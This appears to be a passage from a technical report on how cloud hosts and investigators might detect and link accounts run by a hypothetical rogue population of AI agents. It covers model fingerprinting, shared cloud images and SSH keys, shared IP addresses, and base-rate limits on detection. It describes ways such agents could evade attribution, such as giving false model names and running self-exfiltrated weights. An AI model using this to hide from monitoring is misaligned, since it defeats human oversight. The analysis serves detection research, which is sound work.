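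The researchers also instructed six models to give a false name. The agents did so in 92% of attacks, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8% because it accepted any plausible name. A classifier using style alone still identified the right model 77% of the time, but the test was favourable because the classifier had already seen every model, framework and task. A rogue population with a reason to hide could give its agents the same instruction, so the 90% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

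### Why identical weights can't separate two operators

Suppose an investigator had a perfect method that named the exact weights on every machine. It would still not show whether two machines with the same weights had the same operator. The argument has four premises:

1. Both operators run identical weights.
2. Both use the same settings, including the framework, the system prompt and the sampling settings.
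3. Both agents receive the same inputs, such as tasks, web pages and the results of earlier commands.
4. The investigator sees only what the agents produce, and nothing besides the weights, settings and inputs affects it.

Any given output is therefore equally probable from either operator. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two explanations, is exactly 1, so the output is not evidence for one operator over the other.

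Suppose that with these settings and inputs the model begins 30% of its log entries with "Task complete", whichever operator runs it. The likelihood ratio for an entry that begins this way is 30/30, or 1. Multiplying that ratio across a thousand independent entries still gives 1, so collecting more output doesn't help identify the operator.

A better classifier doesn't help either, because it has only the same outputs to work with. If the two operators are equally likely beforehand, the best possible classifier is right with probability ½ × (1 + TV). TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two operators in the probability of any set of outputs. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so the best accuracy ranges from 50% to 100%. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini et al.) uses the same distance to define how well a step in a decoy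 separates different combinations of model and framework. For two unrelated operators who meet all the premises, the distance is 0 at every step.

The same reasoning applies to the question investigators usually face, whether one operator runs both accounts. If each agent works separately, a pair of outputs is as probable from two strangers' agents as from two agents with one owner. Even identical text doesn't necessarily link the accounts, because an operator can switch off random sampling so that the model always picks its most probable next word. Two strangers who do this with the same prompt should get nearly the same text.

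Premise 3 can fail when agents communicate. If one agent logs in with a password that only the other had found, it has used an input that strangers lacked, and a stranger's agent would be very unlikely to make the same login. The password is then the evidence linking the two agents, and it would be just as strong if they ran two different models, as the group on the July message board did.

The ratio is exactly 1 only if the premises hold exactly. Suppose one operator's private instruction raised the share of its entries beginning with "Task complete" from 30% to 33%. A thousand of those entries would typically give a ratio of about 8 to 1 in favour of that operator. So a small difference can be useful evidence if it is specific to one operator, there is enough output, and the investigator has known samples for comparison.

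### Where operators can differ

An operator can change a downloaded model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on answers written by Llama and another on answers written by Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. An operator who fine-tuned a model on private data might give all its agents a recognisable style. However, the two copies in this experiment were trained on answers from very different models, and lighter fine-tuning could leave a much fainter trace.

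An unfamiliar fine-tune may still be public, because people publish so many of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous paper under review, analyses Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025. Of the 1.88 million models on the site, only about 851,000 passed the paper's filter of 200 total downloads. The remaining models, roughly a million, are public, but few people have downloaded them and an investigator is unlikely to recognise them. Finding one of these on two accounts would narrow the list of possible operators a good deal, but the accounts could still belong to two strangers who found the same upload.

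System prompts can also change behaviour a lot. In one test, Lugoloobi and colleagues gave shopping agents a fixed procedure to follow, such as making one short search and inspecting the results in order. The F1 score of a classifier trained on the original prompts fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining it on examples with the new prompt raised the score to 0.96, so the agents still behaved in ways specific to each model. If one prompt changes behaviour that much, a private prompt shared by many accounts might be detectable. None of the four fingerprinting studies tested this by giving several operators the same model and different private prompts.

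Copied prompts are common enough to cause false links. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of model servers open to the internet, found at least 201 with standardised "uncensored" prompts that remove a model's safety restrictions. The true number is probably higher, because the survey could count only the prompts that servers exposed. Two accounts with the same wording may look like members of an AI population that removed its own restrictions, even though their owners just copied the text from the same place.

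Sampling settings leave a fainter trace. Sun and colleagues had one Llama model answer under four common sampling methods. Given a single answer, their classifier could tell two methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, where chance is 50%, and for one pair it did no better than chance. More answers would help. If the errors were independent and equally common for both methods, a majority vote over 101 answers would raise 59.6% to more than 95%. An investigator with enough text might therefore work out the setting. But software usually comes with default settings, and all customers who don't change them will have the same ones.

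An agent's task can affect its behaviour so strongly that it obscures which model is running. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on the other, the average score dropped from 75–79% to 41–50%. When they trained on one website and tested on the other, it was 26–30%. Two agents in a rogue population could therefore look unrelated if one earned money while the other searched for new machines. Two unconnected shops that check competitors' prices on Amazon could look like one operator.

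Timing was the most informative feature in the same study, but it may partly depend on the rented hardware. The researchers could still identify three models well, with scores of 0.83 to 0.84, when they switched between two programs for serving models. They did not vary the type of processor or its location, so a match in timing could mean that two customers chose the same kind of machine.

### How many people run the same model

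If accounts differ in none of these ways, a model match is stronger evidence the rarer the model is. The largest count of installed models comes from *Silent Brothers*, a survey by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company. They scanned the internet over 293 days and found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries running Ollama, an open-source program that lets people run models on their own hardware. The scan missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, which accepts connections only from the same machine.

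Llama was the top model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS ranked them by number of hosts, number of observations or days online. Most owners also used compressed copies, which store each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts, or roughly 84,000 machines.

Llama and Qwen2 models appeared together on 40,694 hosts, about 23% of the total. Finding both families on two suspect machines is therefore weak evidence that the same operator runs them, since those hosts alone form about 828 million pairs that match in this way.

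Many of the hosts would also fit a general description of a machine running an agent. Nearly half advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model request actions by other software. About 5,000 had advanced capabilities, and these were up 87% of the time on average. By one classification, 32% of all hosts, or about 56,000, were with the largest cloud companies. It is therefore not unusual for a cloud customer to have a machine that is nearly always on and serves a tool-using model.

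The total overstates how many hosts were online at once. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the hosts only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. An installed model was also not necessarily running when the scanner reached its host.

A more serious limitation is that the scan mainly covers small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, because owners need models that fit on commodity hardware. A population of capable agents might need a much larger model. The leading families in the scan were also old by late 2026, when Pasquini and colleagues were testing newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Far fewer customers may run models like these on their own rented machines. If so, a match to one of them would be stronger evidence than a match to a model common in the Ollama scan. Anyone assessing such a match would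 need a count of hosts running that model, preferably among the provider's own customers.

Hugging Face's download records cover both large and small models, and downloads there are less concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded model created between August 2024 and August 2025, accounted for only 2.8% of downloads of models created in that period. This is compatible with the Ollama scan, which grouped language models into families, because the Hugging Face records count each upload separately and include other kinds of model, such as image generators. Concentration also rose in 2025 after several years of decline, with DeepSeek and Qwen among the models gaining share.

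Like framework downloads, model downloads are a rough guide to the number of users, although Hugging Face removes some automated repeats by counting at most one download per user per model per day. The paper treats downloads as a rough measure of attention and reuse, and does not claim they measure deployment.

An exact file match needs careful interpretation. In the records, LM Studio Community had the largest share of downloads for that year's models, with 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek itself with 9.6%. LM Studio Community is one of a growing number of intermediaries that compress and repackage other developers' models. Two strangers who get the same file from one intermediary will have the same hash, and any quirks of the compression will match too. An operator who downloaded the same model from two intermediaries would probably have files with different hashes.

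### Stolen proprietary weights

Almost no innocent customer should be hosting a proprietary model, because its developer has never released the weights. Reliably identifying one on rented hardware would therefore be strong evidence of theft. This would include a rogue population whose proprietary model had copied itself out of its developer's systems.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often the test makes mistakes. If it wrongly names the proprietary model for one in a hundred machines running something else, a positive result is at most 100 times as likely for a machine running a stolen copy as for one that isn't. None of the four fingerprinting studies measured this false positive rate on a large sample of ordinary customers.

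The test can also identify the model correctly when the weights are on another machine. A customer can rent a cheap machine, run an agent framework on it and pay the developer for each answer from the official service. The agent's writing and actions will then come from the proprietary model, although the weights never leave the developer's data centre. A website the agent visits may be unable to tell whether the weights are on the rented machine. A cloud host can check whether the machine has enough memory and processing power to run the model, and whether it exchanges steady traffic with the developer's servers.

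An account holder may also resell access by relaying customers' requests to the official service. If the requests pass through another reseller, the host won't see any traffic to the developer's addresses. Neither arrangement proves that the agent is harmless, since a rogue agent could also pay for the official service, but the model's fingerprint would no longer be evidence of stolen weights.

Imitations are harder to rule out, because an imitation does run on the customer's machine. People can train an open-weight model on a proprietary model's answers, which also gives it that model's style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Their classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% before this training to 59.8% after it.

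The name an agent gives itself does not prove which model it runs on. At one of the decoys in *Say Shibboleth*, 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though none of them was. An investigator who relied on such claims could mistake legal, openly available models for stolen copies of Anthropic's.

The developer could help confirm a theft by comparing a hash of the suspect file with the hash of its own weights file. A match would be close to conclusive, but a cloud host normally can't read its customers' files, and a thief who compressed the weights would have changed the hash. *LLMmap*, by Pasquini and colleagues, describes earlier methods in which the owner trains the model to give a secret response to a trigger question and later sends that question to a suspect server. The right response would be strong evidence against an imitation, because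 its makers are unlikely to have collected that exchange. It would not rule out a server that relays questions to the official service, which would give the same response.

The developer also has to rule out its own legitimate copies. AI companies rent machines from cloud providers, and a developer may have licensed a partner to host its model. An outside investigator who sees a proprietary model running in a commercial data centre could be looking at an authorised copy under an unfamiliar account name.

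Proving that a model's weights were stolen wouldn't identify who is running them. That person could be the thief, a buyer or an employee who took a copy home, and the file wouldn't show whether a human or an AI had moved it. Finding the same stolen weights on two accounts would link them strongly while very few people had the file. If someone posted it publicly, thousands of strangers could download it within days, and any match found after that would be little better evidence of a link than a match on Llama.

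## Shared cloud images and shared internet addresses

Unrelated customers who start machines from the same cloud image get the same files. If the image was badly prepared, those files include secret keys, which investigators normally treat as some of the best evidence that two machines have the same operator. Unrelated customers can also use the same public internet address, at the same time or one after another.

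### What a customer inherits from an image

When a customer starts a machine, the cloud host copies the image onto its disk. Any file the customer doesn't change keeps the hash it had in the image. Images for AI work usually add a graphics driver and the libraries that models need to use the graphics processor, in the versions the image's maker chose. Start-up scripts launch the same services and open the same ports on every machine.

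Balduzzi, Zaddach and colleagues (2012) started and examined 5,303 public images on Amazon's cloud for *A Security Analysis of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud Service*. The average Linux image came with 416 installed packages, 54 running processes and 6 network sockets waiting for connections. Today's images will have different totals, but two customers who pick the same image will still match on hundreds of package versions before either has done anything. Those matches count as a single match, like the traits of one framework installation.

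Some inherited behaviour looks more suspicious than a list of packages. Several images contacted outside servers, apparently to check for updates, and the researchers found it almost impossible to tell these connections from malicious ones. Two Linux images sent the machine's system logs to a remote computer outside the customer's control. If two unrelated customers had used the same one of these images, their machines would have sent logs to the same unknown server, as two members of a centrally controlled population might.

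Investigators can sometimes identify a machine's image by scanning the machine over the network. Balduzzi and colleagues scanned 30 ports on each of Amazon's addresses and found 233,228 running machines. They compared the versions of the machines' network services with those in the images. This matched 7,017 machines to a single image each, and for 63,512 machines it narrowed the candidates to at most 50 images. An investigator who finds two similar machines can use the same comparison to check whether they are similar because of a public image.

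A cloud host can count how many of its customers use an image, but outsiders have little data on this. Security Cafe's *AWS CloudQuarry* (2024) counted 3,173,232 public images across 27 Amazon regions in December 2023, and a single account owned 41% of a random sample of 1,000. Publishers have to release a separate copy for each region, so two unrelated customers, one using the Frankfurt region and the other Oregon, may have identical files under different image identifiers.

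Only the hosts seem to have comparable counts of how many customers use popular AI images. Without those counts, an outsider can't tell whether a concentration of similar machines, such as the OpenClaw machines at Alibaba Cloud, comes from a popular image or from one operator.

### Host keys that come with the image

People usually log in to rented Linux machines over SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote control. Each SSH server has a host key, with a private part that stays on the machine and a public part that the server sends to anyone who connects. The user's software saves the public part and checks it on the next connection to confirm that it has reached the same machine. Each machine normally generates its own key at random, so two machines will practically never generate the same one.

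Security analysts therefore use host keys to find an attacker's other servers. *Active and Passive Collection of SSH key material for cyber threat intelligence* (2022) describes a database built for such searches and a scan of about 10.3 million addresses. Operators replace SSH keys less often than the keys of encrypted websites, so a match can connect machines over a longer period.

This reasoning fails if the image's maker generated the key before saving the image, because every machine started from the image then gets a copy. John Kristoff described a case of this at LightNode, the hosting brand of a Chinese company, on the blog of APNIC (2025), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. He found 30,183 addresses with SSH servers. At two or three keys per machine, he expected 60,000 to 90,000 different keys, but there were only 1,228. More than 10,000 addresses had the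 same key, which came from LightNode's template for the operating system Ubuntu 22.04.

About a third of the machines at LightNode have the Ubuntu key, so if a suspect machine there has it, a stranger's machine would match about one time in three. Even if a second machine belonging to the suspect were certain to match, the likelihood ratio would be only about 3. If each machine had generated its own key, a stranger's machine would almost never match and the ratio would be very large. Kristoff counted addresses, so a machine with several addresses would appear more than once, but he also set up test machines and concluded that the keys came from the templates.

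Farrell (2018), in *Clusters of Re-Used Keys*, scanned mail servers in ten countries and found that shared SSH host keys connected a group of 21 machines in three of those countries. One of the 21 was a server he had rented since 2013. Its key file dated from 2012, before he became a customer, so he expects the key was in the image his hosting provider used that year.

Duplicate keys were common throughout Farrell's scans. Of 18,268 Irish machines with at least one encrypted service, about 53% used a key that also appeared at another address. Many of these duplicates had causes other than shared images. Some products shipped with a demonstration key that customers never replaced, and some machines had several addresses. The largest group, with 1,991 addresses, belonged to about 250 customers of one marketing tool.

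How often a machine's SSH host key comes from its image varies between hosting companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells people who share images derived from public ones to delete the host keys, so that each new machine generates its own. In an answer on its support forum, AWS says that it also audits public images for leftover keys, warns the publisher and affected customers, and makes the image private after a grace period. In 2011, before these measures had had much time to work, Balduzzi and colleagues could use host keys to narrow the source image to a shortlist of 50 or fewer for about 9% of the machines whose SSH servers they could read.

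Even the software that should replace the keys has caused duplicates. Many Linux images use a program called cloud-init to set up a new machine when it first starts. According to *CVE-2018-10896* in Vulners, a database of security flaws, the default settings from version 0.6.2 onward stopped the program from deleting old host keys, so machines cloned from one template could share them.

Container images, which package an application with the files it needs, can have the same fault. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023) examined 337,171 images and found private keys or other secrets in 8.5% of them. When a developer adds an SSH server while building an image, the installer generates a host key, and the build saves that key in the image. About 30% of the 52,107 private keys they found came from build steps that installed an SSH server.

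Internet scan records from October 2022 showed 275,269 machines using 740 of the leaked keys, an average of about 372 machines per key. Only 240 of the machines were SSH servers, probably because most containers don't need one. Most hosted encrypted websites, so matching website keys can fail as evidence for the same reason matching SSH keys can. The share of SSH servers may be higher among rented GPU containers, since customers often log in to those directly.

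An investigator can test for an inherited key by starting a new machine from the same image and comparing the keys. The current image may no longer contain an old key, so it also helps to check whether the key file is older than the account, as Farrell's was. If no public image contains the key and no other customer has it, the match regains most of its strength as evidence, though the key could still come from a private image that a consultant copied to several clients.

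Engineers disagree about what a duplicate SSH key proves. *Same host or different?* (Guilmette, 2018) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which one participant calls matching keys "fairly definitive" evidence that two addresses belong to one machine. Rodney Grimes replies that people often clone machines, keys included, and that a match proves nothing about who controls them. His warning is right for a key of unknown origin, but too strong for a key that someone generated privately and then copied to two machines.

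### Leftover logins and cloud credentials

A login key identifies a user to a machine. The user keeps the private part, and the machine holds the public part in a list of keys it will accept. If the maker of an image forgets to remove their own public key, they can log in to every machine that customers start from that image.

Balduzzi and colleagues found leftover keys or passwords that would allow such logins on 21.8% of the images they examined. They thought the makers had probably left the keys by mistake. If two customers' machines accept the same key, one person could log in to both, but this doesn't show that the person rented them. A record of someone logging in to both machines with that key would be much stronger evidence of a connection, although that person could be an intruder.

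Attackers also install their own keys on machines they break into. *Catch-22*, a 2025 research paper, describes an internet-wide search for 52 such keys that found more than 21,700 compromised systems. A matching key can link the intrusions to one attacker or group. But the owners of the machines are victims, and an investigator who treated them as the operators would have thousands of false positives.

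Images can also contain credentials for services elsewhere. In the Security Cafe study, Eduard Agavriloae and Matei Josephs searched 27,858 public Amazon images and found 121 working access keys, which let software control an Amazon account. Twenty gave full control. They left out marketplace images and publishers with more than 50 images because they expected few secrets there, so their result is weak evidence about the images most customers use.

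Two customers using the same cloud image may unknowingly have the same access key on disk, so the key may not identify a single operator. Anyone else who opens the image can also copy the key and use it. When Agavriloae and Josephs checked 90 days after contacting more than 70 companies, all but ten of the keys still worked. Activity under one of these keys could therefore come from the owner, a thief, or several unconnected thieves.

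### How several customers use one address

An internet connection has an address and a port number at each end. Network address translation, or NAT, lets many machines with private addresses share one public address. For example, three unrelated customers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, could share a public address if their traffic goes through the same gateway, the device that does the translation.

1. Ana's machine, at private address 10.0.0.11, opens a connection to a website from port 50000.
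2. The gateway replaces her private address with its public one, 203.0.113.7, and her port with a free one of its own, 41001. It records the pairing.
3. The website receives the request from 203.0.113.7, port 41001, and sends its answer there.
4. The gateway looks up port 41001 in its records and forwards the answer to Ana.

Ben connects to the same website at the same time, and the gateway gives him port 41002. After Ana's connection ends, the gateway reuses her port for Chloe.

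| Time | Customer | Private address and port | Public address and port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:05 to 14:00:40 | Ana | 10.0.0.11, port 50000 | 203.0.113.7, port 41001 |
| 14:00:05 to 14:01:10 | Ben | 10.0.0.12, port 50000 | 203.0.113.7, port 41002 |
| 14:02:10 to 14:02:30 | Chloe | 10.0.0.13, port 52100 | 203.0.113.7, port 41001 |

If the website logs an attack from 203.0.113.7 at 14:00:20 without the port, either Ana or Ben could be responsible. If it also logs port 41001, the gateway's records point to Ana. But if the website's clock is two minutes fast, it will log the attack at 14:02:20, and the same records will point to Chloe.

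To identify the customer, an investigator therefore needs the public address, port and exact time from the website's log, along with the time zone and any clock error. The investigator also needs the gateway's log of which customer had which port. That log must include the destination if the gateway lets two customers use the same public port at once to connect to different destinations, as some do. Many web servers don't record the visitor's port by default. If either log is missing, the investigator may be unable to narrow the address down to one customer.

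### Which arrangements mix unrelated customers

How much a shared address proves depends on whose gateway it is.

| Arrangement | Who uses the address | What a match usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier network | Many subscribers of one internet provider | The same internet provider |
| One customer's cloud gateway | Machines in that customer's private network | The same cloud customer |
| Provider-wide gateway | Unrelated customers whose machines have no public address | The same cloud host |
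| Serverless or build service | Unrelated customers' jobs, together or in turn | The same service |
| GPU-rental containers | Customers renting parts of one physical machine | The same machine or site |
| VPN | Unrelated subscribers who chose the service | The same VPN |

A shared address is good evidence of common control mainly when it belongs to a gateway that a customer set up in its own private network. Even then, the customer may not control every agent behind the gateway. A company that sells hosted AI assistants could route the traffic of all its clients' agents through one gateway, and a website would then receive requests from a single address that came from hundreds of agents with different users and instructions.

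Serverless services run a customer's code on request, on machines that the provider manages, and build services compile and test software on temporary machines. Both can send unrelated customers' traffic from the same pool of addresses. However, some let a customer route traffic through a private gateway with its own address, so an investigator can't tell from the service's name whether customers shared an address. The investigator has to ask the provider how the account's traffic left the provider's network.

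GPU-rental companies often divide one machine among several customers, giving each a separate container. If the containers use the machine's public address, unrelated customers may share an address and a GPU model. They may also have chosen the same AI image from the company's menu. These matches would all result from how one company rents out its machines.

VPN users send their traffic through a company's servers to protect their privacy, reach an office network or get around censorship. Carrier networks share addresses among subscribers because IPv4, the older system that is still widely used, has only 4.3 billion addresses. Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or even thousands of an internet provider's subscribers may share one address without knowing it.

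### How carrier-shared addresses fare in practice

Giotsas and Fayed published that study in October 2025 for Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. They wanted to recognise carrier-shared addresses so that security systems could treat the people using them more fairly. They gathered addresses of known type from network path measurements, public registration records and address names containing terms such as "cgnat". They collected VPN addresses from public directories and by subscribing to VPN services.

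Conference slides by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, report 215,770 carrier-shared addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 addresses without large-scale sharing. The team trained a classifier on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, keeping neighbouring addresses on the same side of the split. The classifier relied mainly on measures of diversity, such as the number of different browsers, TLS signatures and destinations behind an address.

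The classifier was 98% accurate on the test data, but the team inferred the training labels itself, so some answers counted as correct could repeat errors in those labels. Accuracy was 96% in a separate check on data from a mobile carrier and a set of proxies, which is somewhat reassuring.

Cloudflare then compared how its systems and customers treated the two kinds of subscriber address. Its bot detector labelled a median of 4.8% of requests from carrier-shared addresses as automated, against 4.7% for other addresses. But websites using Cloudflare were three times as likely to rate-limit carrier-shared addresses (restrict how many requests they could make). Carrier-shared addresses also sent proportionally 16 times as many requests. Many people sharing an address can easily exceed a limit meant for one visitor, even if none of them is doing anything unusual.

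The study covers internet subscribers and does not measure how cloud customers fare behind shared gateways. The classifier might also do badly there. If fifty strangers run the same agent framework behind one cloud gateway, their browsers and TLS signatures may be nearly identical, which could make them look like a single user.

### Websites that share an address

Shared addresses also cause mistakes at the receiving end of a connection. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) describes an Austrian court order of August 2022 that made internet providers block 11 of the company's addresses to stop access to 14 websites accused of copyright infringement. Thousands of other websites used the same addresses, and people in Austria couldn't reach them for two days.

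Cloudflare is not neutral, since the court blocked its addresses, but it supports its argument with a large count. It looked up about 255 million website names and found them on only about 16 million addresses. Fewer than ten addresses accounted for 20% of the names. In the data, 43.7% of the addresses had just one name, though they may have had others that Cloudflare didn't check.

The Austrian addresses belonged to websites, not to customers' outgoing traffic, but an investigator linking accounts could easily make the same mistake. If two machines contact the same address as a known rogue agent, and that address belongs to a large delivery network, one machine may be fetching a software manual and the other a weather forecast. The website's name, when available, is much better evidence than the address.

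### Addresses that change hands

When a cloud customer deletes a machine, its public address normally returns to the host's pool, and the host can give it to someone else. Suppose an agent attacks a website on Monday, its operator deletes the machine it ran on on Tuesday, and a bakery rents a server with the same address on Wednesday. A blocklist that still includes the address on Friday will block the bakery. If an investigator then asks the host who has the address, the host will name the bakery.

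The host's assignment records can prevent this mistake if they give the exact start and end of each customer's use. An investigator should find out who had the address at the moment of the attack, and check that two accounts used it at the same time before treating it as a link. An old sighting can still be relevant, because customers can reserve an address and keep it for years.

Researchers also have to account for reassigned addresses. Giotsas and Fayed analysed traffic in 24-hour periods partly because internet providers reassign subscribers' addresses. Farrell compared Irish scans from 2017 and 2018 and found that only a shared address linked some groups of machines across the two years, and a different machine could have taken over that address in between. Reassignment may also help explain why SentinelLABS saw many Ollama hosts only once. None of these studies measured how often a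 released cloud address still has a bad reputation when a new customer receives it, so there is no standard for how much less weight to give an old blocklist entry.

A new customer's address can have a bad reputation even if nobody has misused it. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other abuse, has put LightNode's whole network on a blocklist for networks with the worst behaviour. The network has about 180,000 addresses, and Kristoff describes the company as relatively popular. If two LightNode customers choose Ubuntu 22.04, their machines will have the same host key and addresses on the same blocklist from the first day.

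## What base rates imply for a flagged account

A cloud host could flag every account that has a particular combination of traces, such as a certain agent framework and a certain open-weight model. How likely a flagged account is to be rogue depends partly on how many innocent accounts have the same combination and how many rogue accounts are on the host.

### Bayes' rule and an invented example

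The calculation uses the base rate, b, and two properties of the test. The detection rate, d, is the share of rogue accounts the test flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of innocent accounts it flags.

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. For a flagged account, the rule is:

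odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio = b/(1 − b) × d/f

Investigators usually want to know the precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are rogue. Among N accounts, N × b are rogue, and the test flags N × b × d of them. The other N × (1 − b) are innocent, and the test flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

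A hypothetical cloud host has 5,000,000 accounts, 500 of which belong to a rogue population. Its detection test flags 90% of the rogue accounts and 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Rogue | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 49,995 | 50,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 4,949,505 | 4,949,555 |
| Total | 500 | 4,999,500 | 5,000,000 |

Only 450 of the 50,445 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the test, the odds that an account was rogue were 1 to 9,999. A rogue account is 90 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one, so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111.

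The test is still useful as a filter, because it shortens the list of suspects from five million accounts to about fifty thousand and misses only a tenth of the rogue ones. But a host that suspended every flagged account would suspend 111 innocent customers for each rogue account.

If the test caught all 500 rogue accounts, precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Reducing the false-positive rate has a much larger effect, as the table shows for a detection rate of 90%.

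| Share of innocent accounts flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49,995 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 5,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 11,000 | About 450 | 50% |
| 1 in 1.1 million | About 4.5 | 99% |

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is made up, since nobody has confirmed a rogue population. But *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) describes ratios of 1 malicious example to 10,000 harmless ones as common.

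### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

The best-known version of this argument in computer security is in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). The paper starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

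Axelsson imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion, it can raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it raises them on 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms will be right, and he expects everyone to ignore them. He concludes that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

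He chose these figures himself and calls the probabilities subjective, but the conclusion depends only on intrusions being rare, so it would hold even if the figures were considerably wrong. Several real detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though some that looked for known attack patterns came close to his requirement. He thought it would take as much work to prove that detectors could never succeed as to prove that they could.

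Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false-alarm rates had improved about tenfold at best. He calculated that on a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, a tool that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets (the small units in which data travels) would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 an hour, so each shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts. The figure is so large partly because he counts every packet separately, and he acknowledges that the problem is smaller when a tool examines whole sessions.

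If each check took five minutes, one person would need about 4,200 hours, or two working years, to check the 50,445 flagged accounts in the invented example. Five minutes is probably too short to work out who operates an account. At an hour each, the checks would take about 25 working years.

### Rates per check and rates per account

Axelsson left open what a detector should count as one case, and the choice also matters for cloud accounts. Suppose a test wrongly flags an innocent account 1 time in 10,000, and the host runs it daily. If the errors are independent, each innocent account has a 3.6% chance of being flagged at least once in a year, and the host will flag about 179,000 innocent customers. The number will be lower if the same unusual customers repeatedly trigger the test. Before using a false-positive rate in Bayes' rule, an investigator needs to know whether it applies to a single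 check or to an account over the whole period of monitoring.

The same argument applies to people. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that because hackers are such a small share of users, a user who sets off an alarm may still be more likely to be an ordinary user than a hacker, even with a good detection system.

### How published scores can mislead

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a test classifies correctly, is a poor measure when the target is rare. The hypothetical test is 99.0% accurate because it does not flag nearly five million innocent accounts. A test that never flagged any account would be 99.99% accurate. Erbacher considers accuracy irrelevant to intrusion detection for this reason.

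He also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of harmless cases that a test flags, and others mean the share of its alarms that are false. In the example, the test flags 1% of innocent accounts, but 99.1% of its flags are false. A supplier could honestly report either number as the test's false alarm rate.

Even a published precision may not apply to a new setting. Erbacher mentions a test dataset in which 40% of the cases were attacks. With that share of attacks, the same invented test would have a precision of 98.4%. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend reporting precision for rare threats but warn that it misleads if the data contain too many of them.

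Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy in 10% of them. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 77% of those who answered thought the fallacy was common in security research. Part of the difference may be because Arp and colleagues gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

The problem also surprises people who build detectors. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's own built-in tools. It produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they later attributed to the base rate.

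### How many innocent accounts a proof would take

A supplier might say that its test flags only 1 in 1.1 million innocent accounts, the rate needed for 99% precision in the example. The host could check this by running the test on accounts it knows to be innocent. If the false-positive rate is f, the chance of no false flags among n independent accounts is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is about 3. If the test flags none of the n accounts, the host can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n.

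*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report that a complication has never happened to their patients. If a cloud host checked 300 innocent accounts and flagged none, its false-positive rate would probably be below 1%. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 11,000 would take about 33,000 innocent accounts with no false flags, and showing that it was below 1 in 1.1 million would take about 3.3 million, or two-thirds of the invented host's customers. A single false flag among n innocent accounts would raise the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The host would then need about 5.2 million innocent accounts to show a rate below 1 in 1.1 million, which is more than it has.

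The host also has to know that the accounts are innocent. If it picked 3.3 million customers at random, about 330 would be rogue. Even a test that never flagged an innocent customer would flag about 300 of these, and the host would count them as false positives. The test would appear to have a false-positive rate of 1 in 11,000, a hundred times the rate the host was trying to prove.

Running the test on account records from 2015 would partly measure its false positive rate, because those accounts can't have belonged to a rogue population of AI agents. But their owners weren't running agent frameworks either, so the records wouldn't show how often the test flags innocent customers who do.

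The 3/n rule also assumes that the accounts are independent and that future customers will resemble them. Ten thousand machines that share a host key because they were built from one template provide little more evidence than one such machine. A new product can change the customer base quickly. A test that made no errors in December 2025 might have wrongly flagged thousands of people a month later, when the number of exposed OpenClaw installations grew twentyfold in a week.

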